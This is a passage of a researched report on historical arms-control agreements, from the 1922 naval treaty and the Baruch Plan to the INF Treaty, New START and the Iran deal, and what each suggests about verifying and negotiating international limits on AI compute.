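The first three ceilings for capital ships were in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech.

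Exceptions made the sacrifice easier to accept. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. In exchange, the United States completed two of its unfinished ships and Britain built two new ones. Each power could also turn two ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers. It had to sink the rest, break them up or use them as targets. It had to make these ships unfit for combat within six months of the treaty taking effect and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

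The ban on new fortifications covered American islands in the western Pacific, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, including Formosa (now Taiwan). It excluded Hawaii, and it applied to British possessions only east of the 110th meridian, so Britain could still build its base at Singapore.

### Why it needed no inspectors

The treaty has no inspection clause. The powers only had to tell one another which ships they were replacing, how large each new ship was, and when they authorized, began and finished it. They could rely on these reports because a battleship was nearly impossible to build in secret. The American battleship *Washington*, for example, was 624 feet long. Its builders started work in June 1919, launched it in September 1921 and had not finished it when the powers signed the treaty. Foreign naval attachés and spies could watch the shipyards without learning much else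 about a country's defenses, so the transparency–security trade-off hardly arose.

A small violation would also have mattered little. If Japan had hidden one extra 35,000-ton battleship, its tonnage would have risen from 60 to 67 percent of the American total. It would have needed several such ships to threaten the balance, and each one would have made discovery more likely. According to a history by the U.S. Naval Institute, the powers scrapped their ships exactly as the treaty directed. The U.S. Navy sank the *Washington* as a target in November 1924.

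A ship's capabilities were harder to observe than its existence. According to Markle, American codebreakers learned from Japanese naval messages that the rebuilt battleship *Nagato* could reach 26 knots, which led the US Navy to design its next battleships for 27. After the limits expired, Japan built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world, in great secrecy to conceal their guns and armor. Although the government was determined to rearm, breakout was slow, and the ships did not join the fleet until the early 1940s.

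### Competition moves to other ships

The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. Navies could build as many smaller ships as they liked. Hughes had proposed limiting cruisers and destroyers to 450,000 tons for the United States, 450,000 for Britain and 270,000 for Japan, with separate ceilings for submarines, but the final treaty included none of these limits.

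The new rivalry therefore centered on cruisers, many of them built up to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. In 1925 the US Navy asked for such cruisers, along with longer-range submarines and more carrier aircraft, to make up for its lack of Pacific bases. Congress authorized eight cruisers but at first paid for only two. In the years after the treaty, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined.

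Hughes's plan had also set no limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt some kinds of commercial aircraft for military use, an early form of the dual-use problem. In December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

In 1927 the three main naval powers met in Geneva to limit cruisers and other smaller ships. The British insisted on having the most cruisers, the Japanese wanted a better ratio than they had in battleships, and the Americans wanted to apply the battleship ratio to smaller ships too. The talks broke down after seven weeks. A second attempt, in London in 1930, succeeded. Japan accepted almost 70 percent of American tonnage in smaller ships overall but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to finish its heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan's actual ratio would be about 72 percent in 1935.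 The powers also extended the halt on new battleships through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

### How the limits ended

Many Japanese naval officers had resented the 60 percent ratio from the start. On the day Japan accepted it, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, an opponent of the minister with the same surname, declared that war with America had begun. His faction also fought the London treaty, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get it approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Opponents of the treaties then forced the treaties' supporters out of the navy's senior posts.

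Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and later left the League of Nations. It now demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Notice from any one power ended the treaty for all five. Japan's delegates walked out of a last conference in London on 15 January 1936 when the other powers refused it an equal ceiling. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March without Japan, and the Washington limits expired on 31 December 1936.

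The Naval Institute's history also blames American and British leaders, who made little effort to save the system, partly because they expected to win a new race. Economic thinking had also changed. In 1921 governments believed that cutting military budgets would restore prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they had seen spending, even on warships, revive their economies. The treaty had no means of keeping a member that openly wanted to leave. Still, it had saved the powers a great deal of money for over a decade, and Japan left by giving notice, as the treaty allowed.

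### The shipbuilders and William Shearer

Governments owned the warships, so private shipbuilders lost future orders rather than property. Of the 16 capital ships in the 1916 program, American yards finished only three as battleships. Limits on cruisers would have taken more work from the yards.

Three American shipbuilding companies paid William Shearer, a campaigner for a bigger navy, to attend the 1927 Geneva conference. He had already sought a court order to stop the government from sinking ships under the Washington treaty, according to United Press Association's *U.S. Naval Scandal*. *Naval Propaganda* reported that Viscount Bridgeman, Britain's navy minister during the conference, accused him of distributing "violent attacks" on British policy in Geneva. The affair became a scandal in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay. TIME's *National Affairs* reported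 his claim that he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference. President Herbert Hoover publicly asked the companies to explain themselves, and the Senate opened an inquiry.

The companies admitted paying Shearer but denied the alleged purpose. The president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation, whose yard built the *Washington*, testified that Shearer received about $46,750 from the three firms and had no authority to join the fight over cruisers, according to *Shipbuilding Firms*. Charles Schwab, chairman of Bethlehem Steel, called the hiring "most unwise" in testimony quoted in Australian Press Association's *Payments to Geneva Agent*, and said he had learned of it only months later.

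Shearer probably didn't change the result. According to the Australian Press Association's *Big Navy Propaganda*, he testified that no American delegate had wanted the talks to fail, even though he was suing for more pay and had a reason to exaggerate his importance. The Naval Institute's history attributes the failure to the delegations' conflicting aims, their quarrels and their leaders' lack of interest. The shipbuilders also spent $143,000 seeking a 1928 law on merchant shipping, about three times what they paid Shearer. They had a clear motive to oppose naval limits, but the evidence that they wrecked the conference is weak.

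### How far the case carries to compute

Some conditions that helped in 1922 also exist for AI. Hughes could negotiate with a few powers because they owned most of the world's warships, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI chips. The largest data centers, like battleships, are hard to hide. But unlike a battleship, whose purpose is obvious, a data center looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Limits on its use would therefore require closer checks than the naval powers accepted. Nuclear treaties are a better precedent for such checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws "qualified optimism" from their record, at least for AI development that needs very large amounts of compute.

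A more serious difference is that AI chips bring in revenue, whereas battleships earned nothing and cost money every year for crew, fuel and repairs. When rivals scrapped their ships together, each saved money and kept roughly the same relative strength, so the naval treaty would have appealed even to a government that cared only about its budget. If the owners of AI chips scrapped them together, they might also keep their relative positions, but they would all lose income. An agreement to destroy compute would therefore have to offer enough security to outweigh a large economic loss. A cap on training runs would cost much less because owners would keep their chips.

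The naval powers were also giving up battleships at a time when their value was in doubt. Lloyd George thought the age of the battleship was over, and critics in several countries argued that submarines and aircraft had made it obsolete. Most admirals disagreed, so the sacrifice was real, but the politicians who made it could regard it as small. By contrast, the companies and governments now buying AI chips expect the chips to become more valuable.

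The powers destroyed their surplus warships, kept the rest under national command and promised not to give or sell any to foreign navies. None contributed ships to a shared fleet. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can accept caps and some destruction, but not that they will pool their arms. The governments also owned the ships they scrapped, whereas most of the AI chips a government might give up belong to private companies.

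The cruiser race illustrates the risk of limiting only one measure of strength. A limit on FLOP would likewise push developers toward whatever it left out, such as post-training and better algorithms. Negotiators could lower the limit or add new ones, but the naval powers did not do so until 1930, eight years after the treaty.

Resentment like Japan's would also be hard to avoid in an AI treaty. Hughes based his ratio on the fleets that the powers already had or were building. The same method, applied to Epoch AI's estimates of where new AI compute has gone since 2022, would give China roughly 14 percent of the American allowance, far below the 60 percent that Japanese officers considered an insult. China would probably accept a cap only if it got a much larger share than it has now, or a concession as valuable to it as the limit on Pacific bases was to Japan.

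## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would take over the world's uranium and the plants that turned it into bomb material. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its atomic bombs. The plan went further than earlier naval disarmament, in which countries scrapped warships but never handed any to a common fleet. The Soviet Union refused, and neither side gave up anything. The plan is the closest precedent for a global laboratory that takes over advanced AI, and some modern proposals copy it.

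### Where the plan came from

Officials were thinking about a nuclear arms race before anyone had a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the American, British and Canadian governments called for international control. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study how to achieve it.

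To prepare an American proposal, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the chairman of a government electricity company, led them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best-known physicist of the bomb project, supplied many of the ideas, and the other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They finished the plan, which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March 1946, after seven weeks of nearly full-time work.

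### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants first tried to design a system of inspections but gave up. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explained that much of the path from uranium ore to a power plant is also the path to a bomb. If countries could run their own plants and promised only not to make weapons, inspectors would have to judge whether someone was using a lawful plant unlawfully. One uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked.

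The consultants doubted that capable people would take jobs as inspectors. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they did not know. Countries would also have a reason to start secret work, because each would suspect the others.

The Baruch Plan proposed to forbid dangerous nuclear activities to everyone except a new Atomic Development Authority. If only the Authority may mine uranium, inspectors need only find another uranium mine to prove a violation. A cap on AI training runs simplifies inspection in the same way.

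The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines, refineries and production plants, eventually including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It alone would study atomic explosives, so that no country could know more about them than the Authority. Countries and companies could still operate research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry and, later, generate power under license. Uranium was a good point of control because it was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was useful only in combination with it. Compute is a good point of control now for much the same reason.

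The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and each host seized the plants on its own soil, no country would be far ahead. But a country that seized a plant could also build a bomb sooner. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months. An international AI laboratory with data centers in several countries would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because a host could start using a seized cluster almost immediately.

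The report also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, which the consultants hoped would make the fuel useless for bombs but still good for power. They admitted that a country could remove the isotope with enough effort. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that other scientists criticized the idea soon after the report came out, and that it never worked as hoped.

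### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch insisted on the power to make policy and refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He gave his speech on 14 June 1946.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but added penalties for violations. The consultants had relied on early warning, which would leave other countries time to respond to a violation. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties, so Baruch proposed removing the veto in atomic matters.

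The veto dominated the debate, although it probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down anyway. The other countries could then go to war without the Council's permission, and a vote would not make their threat of war more credible. But Soviet officials saw the veto as their only protection in an organization where the United States and its allies had most of the votes. By opposing it, Baruch challenged the provision they cared about most while adding very little security.

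He was also gentler with private business. Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan as leaving mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is vaguer. Baruch wanted to bring uranium under the Authority's "dominion", let the form of control vary from deposit to deposit, and otherwise interfere as little as possible with existing companies.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty that began with disarmament. Every country would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, the parties would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, reports that Gromyko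 would consider measures to enforce the ban only after it was in effect, and that he refused to weaken the veto.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step** | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them | The same, once states have adopted a charter | States ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| **American bomb production** | Stops at some later date, left open | Stops once controls and punishments are working | Stops at the start |
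| **Dangerous plants** | The Authority runs them | The Authority runs them | States keep them |
| **Response to a violation** | Other states have time to act | Punishment without a veto | National laws; the Council keeps its veto |

The consultants' report already contained most of the order of steps that critics often blame on Baruch. Barnard and colleagues called control of raw materials the Authority's first job. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee added in its cover letter that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when the Authority began operating.

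### Who goes first

The two proposals sought roughly the same outcome, with no national bombs and some form of international control. They differed over who would take the first risk. The United States would not disarm before controls worked, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls while the United States was armed.

Both governments had good reasons for their positions. American forces in Europe had shrunk, while the Soviet army kept 175 divisions even after demobilizing, so American officials counted on the bomb to deter an invasion. If the United States destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union then refused to admit inspectors, American officials would have nothing to bargain with. Soviet officials feared that a survey would reveal targets for American bombers. Their fear was reasonable, because American planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty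 finding targets there, and several American generals favored attacking before it had a bomb.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. In his view, Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

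Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side and no agreement is worth 0. A side that takes the other's concession and then withdraws gets 12 and leaves the other with −5. In Baruch's order, the Soviet Union reveals its mines and laboratories first. The United States can then complete the agreement for 10 or withdraw for 12, so it withdraws. Soviet negotiators expect this and refuse to go first, because they prefer 0 to −5. In Gromyko's order, the United States moves first and has the same worry. Neither side will begin, even though both would prefer a completed agreement to none.

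Zaidi and Dafoe find two separate obstacles in the Baruch Plan case, the sequencing problem and the transparency–security trade-off. The sequencing problem can block an agreement that both sides would willingly keep once it was in force, while the trade-off can rule out an agreement even in its final form.

The obvious remedy was to proceed in smaller steps, with each side conceding in turn, but the concessions were hard to divide. The United States might have halted bomb production when Soviet mines were opened to inspectors, then destroyed some bombs as inspectors reached the laboratories. Each side would have had less to gain by leaving at any stage and more left to lose. However, the United States had only about seven bombs in early 1946, so holding back even a few would have meant keeping much of the arsenal. The Soviet concession was information, which the Americans could not have returned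 if the talks failed.

American officials also resisted looser schedules. In November 1945, Bush had proposed stages that began with scientific exchange, moved on to inspection, and ended with the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's version allowed the parties to start one stage before finishing the previous one. When Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow that December without some of the passages on stages, Truman was angry, and Byrnes had to put them back.

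### The vote and the arms race

The talks continued through the autumn. In a text of 5 December, preserved in translation by the Wilson Center (1946), Baruch argued that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it and had to be part of a complete treaty on control. On the morning of 30 December, Gromyko again asked for an early ban, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Commission adopted a report along American lines that day. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

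Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but UN Security Council records show that the Commission sent its report to the Council the day after the vote. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council, so the abstentions were enough to defeat it. The United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952.

Neither country had slowed its weapons program in the meantime. In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947, about 50 in 1948, and more than 10,000 by 1959. Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima. In 1946 his scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. They got some help from an official American history of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The Soviet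 Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which was close to what Bush and Conant had expected. But General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years, and Truman believed in a long monopoly largely because of him. Groves thought the United States and its allies could corner the world's high-grade uranium. He kept this effort secret, so hardly anyone could question the forecast that rested on it. Secrecy also misled American military planners, who assumed in January 1946 that they had 196 bombs, nearly 30 times the real number. A government has much less reason to make concessions if it expects to stay ahead for twenty years rather than four.

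### Whether either side meant it

*The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, describes the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Historians have since become more skeptical. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants believed in their own proposal, but conclude that Baruch was only weakly committed to an agreement, if at all. He and his advisers thought they had made the best offer the country could safely make. If the Soviet Union rejected it, the United States would keep what they expected to be a long lead. Shane Maddock, one of the historians they cite, describes the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start. Truman's position is less clear. He was interested enough to let the plan go forward, but had lost interest by mid-1946.

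The Soviet side was probably no more sincere. Historians think Gromyko put forward his draft for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American program, without expecting anyone to accept it. Documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that in October Molotov proposed to Stalin that they link the atomic talks to wider disarmament talks.

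Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, the American and Soviet governments were quarreling over Eastern Europe and Iran, and each thought it could manage an arms race. In their view, clearer policymaking in Washington would not have saved the plan, and success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two countries.

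They are probably right, but the evidence is limited because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is consistent with Stalin wanting the bomb regardless of what the United States did, but also with him refusing only to give it up first. The United States never offered to stop production at the outset, so nobody can say how Stalin would have responded.

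### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about governing AI and other powerful technologies. Their first lesson is that a frightening new technology can turn proposals that would normally sound naive into official policy. This happened in 1946, but official support did not require the United States to give up anything until it had to transfer a plant, and it never reached that point. A government's endorsement of a joint AI laboratory would be similarly weak evidence that it intended to hand over chips. Setting a date to stop or transfer something specific would be much better evidence.

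Another suggestion, based mainly on two examples, is to look for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, called for international control just before he retired, and Byrnes set up the Acheson committee when his own influence was fading. Such officials might be bolder, but they are also poorly placed to carry anything out, as when somebody else rewrote the plan that Byrnes's committee had produced.

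The warning about secrecy is better supported. Groves's forecast distorted American policy because so few people could check it. Outsiders can now roughly estimate how many chips each country has, but they know less about how far ahead a developer's unreleased models are. A government could still overestimate its lead by relying on the few people who do know.

Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that control is easier when dangerous uses can be cleanly separated from productive ones. The consultants thought denaturing would help with this, but it didn't. Better algorithms would likewise make a FLOP limit less effective at separating the two. The consultants expected the boundary they had drawn to shift, and wanted the Authority to keep doing research so that it would notice. An AI agreement would need a similarly well-informed body, whether or not that body trained models itself.

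*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was part of the reason, but the United States was willing, at least on paper, to give up a great deal of it if others went first. A blog post, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. Later events partly support this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch's Authority, still exists. Later nuclear agreements relied on inspecting plants and weapons that states kept, though the two superpowers still built thousands of bombs first.

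The sequencing problem may be milder for AI in one respect. In 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons to give up. Today both the United States and China have large clusters and capable models, and they could pause training runs on the same day. A pause is also easy to undo, so a country that stopped first would lose only time if the other didn't follow. Later steps would be harder. Neither government could take back the details of its models or data centers after showing them to inspectors, and the leader would still have the models it had already trained, much as the United States would have kept its bombs under Baruch's plan.

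Other differences make an agreement less likely. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable leveling off for AI, so a country that accepted a cap could never be sure it had enough. Hiroshima had also shown the diplomats of 1946 the danger they were trying to control, while the risks of advanced AI are still mostly theories and forecasts.

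### Private owners

The American government had paid for the bomb project and controlled its plants, so with the Senate's agreement it could have given them to the Authority without buying out shareholders. The project had cost about $1.9 billion, which Zaidi and Dafoe convert to $48 billion in 2011 dollars. Even after adjusting for inflation since 2011, that is well under half of the $210 billion in capital spending that Fitzgerald counts for four hyperscalers in the third quarter of 2026.

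Private property was a minor issue in 1946. Barnard and colleagues asked how the Authority should compensate countries and individuals for uranium it took over, but left the answer for later. They could postpone this because uranium still had few commercial uses, whereas AI chips already bring in revenue.

A monopoly like the Authority's would also cap training at every company outside it, so frontier developers would have to give up their next models even if they kept all their chips. Monsanto and General Electric, whose executives helped write the 1946 plan, had no comparable business to lose.

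## The INF Treaty, New START and the Iran nuclear deal

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for inspecting nuclear plants that stayed under national control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. In return, they may use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to help them do so and to negotiate an end to the arms race. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to make them. The inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities in 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate has no deadline and no inspectors to check it, so the United States and the Soviet Union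 had to negotiate limits on their own weapons separately.

### Destroying a class of missiles

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile whose three warheads could strike separate targets in Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to base 572 American missiles there from 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981 to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet negotiators refused, walked out in November 1983 as the American deployment began, and returned in 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* contains its text and history.

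The Soviet Union thus accepted roughly the trade it had refused six years earlier. By then the United States had deployed the missiles it had earlier only planned, but Gorbachev had also come to power, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, along with their launchers. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. According to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary by Atomic Archive, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but the treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Some Soviet soldiers told an American interpreter that they were sad to destroy equipment they had looked after carefully, but she never met one who thought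 the treaty was a mistake.

The United States and the Soviet Union could give up the missiles banned by the INF Treaty because both still had thousands of warheads on long-range missiles, submarines and aircraft. Each could also remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system from a missile before destroying it, so the treaty did not reduce the supply of bomb material.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

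American negotiators had been asking for inspections on Soviet soil for more than 30 years, and under the INF Treaty they got several hundred. Harahan (1993) describes the system in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and updated it every six months. To check the lists, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams made 31 in the summer of 1988, counting 7,681 items between them. Other teams watched the missiles being destroyed. Each country could also make short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first and ten a year by the end.

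Satellites did some of the monitoring. Up to six times a year, either country could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a base for long-range mobile missiles and roll the missiles into view. The host had six hours to comply.

The hardest problem was a factory in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, and both missiles left the plant by rail in similar canisters. The clearest difference was the SS-25's second stage, which was 20 centimeters longer.

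The INF Treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live in Votkinsk and watch the factory gates day and night for up to 13 years. They measured the rail cars leaving the factory and could X-ray the larger ones. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened. They could check what the factory shipped, but they could never enter it to see how it built anything.

This arrangement is a good example of how to ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors outside a chip factory could similarly count the chips that left it while learning little about how the factory made them. The method would not work at a data center, where inspectors would have to detect a forbidden computation.

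The Soviet Union got the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The plant belonged to a private company, Hercules, which had to work behind a two-mile fence while Soviet inspectors monitored the 400 to 500 vehicles that entered and left each week. The inspectors could look inside any vehicle big enough to hold a Pershing motor. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, praised the company's cooperation after what Harahan calls a difficult start. He promised that American escorts would make sure the inspectors "do what they have to, but no more".

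Private ownership therefore does not rule out foreign inspection. But Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors a year before the inspectors came, so it lost little new business from the ban itself, and it depended on the government for military orders. A cloud company with thousands of commercial customers has much more to lose from having foreign inspectors on site, and the government has less leverage over it.

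Lajoie said his teams could visit particular sites and become more confident about them, but that the treaty gave them no right to go anywhere at any time.

### The dispute over a Russian missile

The inspections ended in June 2001, when the 13 years ran out. The ban had no end date, so for the next 18 years each country had to rely on its satellites and spies.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty prohibited. American officials later identified it as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometers, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defense launchers in Romania that Russia said could also fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed a launcher and missile container to journalists and foreign attachés. The display did not resolve the dispute,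 because observers cannot determine a missile's range by looking at it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal the following month, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

Continued inspections might not have prevented the INF Treaty's collapse, because they might have missed the 9M729 missile. The gate monitors at Votkinsk watched for ballistic missiles, and the 9M729 was a cruise missile made by a different company. It looked legal, and its compliance depended on its range, which the treaty defined as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Inspectors could not have determined that distance by measuring the missile.

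China gave American officials another reason to leave. It had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the ranges the United States had given up.

### New START

New START, signed in 2010, set limits for the United States and Russia instead of requiring them to destroy a whole class of weapons. Each country could have up to 1,550 nuclear warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, even though it could carry more.

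Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads first, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

New START limited the number of warheads ready for use but not the number in storage. Russia and the United States have about 4,000 warheads each, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *Russia says ready to talk to US on nuclear limits*, so the limit covered well under half of either stockpile. Some of the rest are short-range weapons, but both countries could exceed the limit by putting others back onto missiles that now carry fewer warheads than they have room for.

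Verification under New START stopped long before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear bases while the United States and its allies were supporting Ukraine against it. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but it stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own.

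New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which Russia and the United States had used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Donald Trump refused and called for a new agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026).

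China has refused to join such talks. Its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and the Pentagon expects 1,000 by the end of the decade. China argues that it is still far behind. A three-way agreement based on existing stockpiles would limit China to about 15 percent of the American number, a worse ratio than the one Japanese officers resented in 1922. An equal ceiling near the American level would let China build up to several times as many warheads as it has now.

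### What has replaced it

No treaty has replaced New START. In September 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman said that arms control talks with the US should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists the declaration's four points, none of which concerns AI. The declaration contains no deadline, format or commitment to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Trump, who had wanted talks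 on giving up nuclear weapons, said after the meeting, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them."

The 1985 statement was just as vague, and the INF Treaty followed two years later, so vague wording alone is weak evidence of failure. But in 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union were already negotiating about particular missiles. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests small first steps, such as an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with the other two. More ambitiously, all three could voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 missiles and bombers. China might accept because it would probably stay below that number even with a missile in every launcher it has, but for the same reason it would be giving up very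 little.

### Iran's centrifuges and breakout time

The Iran deal of 2015 put surplus enrichment equipment into storage. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and a bomb about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the percentage, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. Inspectors can detect the change, but other governments then need time to respond. Negotiators therefore designed the deal around breakout time, here the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

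Ignoring delays, the calculation is simple:

*T* = *W* / (*N* × *s*)

Here *W* is the enrichment work that one bomb requires, *N* is the number of centrifuges and *s* is the work each does in a year. *W* is about 5,000 separative work units when the starting material is natural uranium. Iran's oldest and most common centrifuge model did about 0.9 units a year.

Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, but only about half were running. With all of them running, *T* is three and a half months. The deal cut the number to about 6,100, which raises *T* to eleven months. American officials gave similar estimates of two to three months before the deal and about a year under it.

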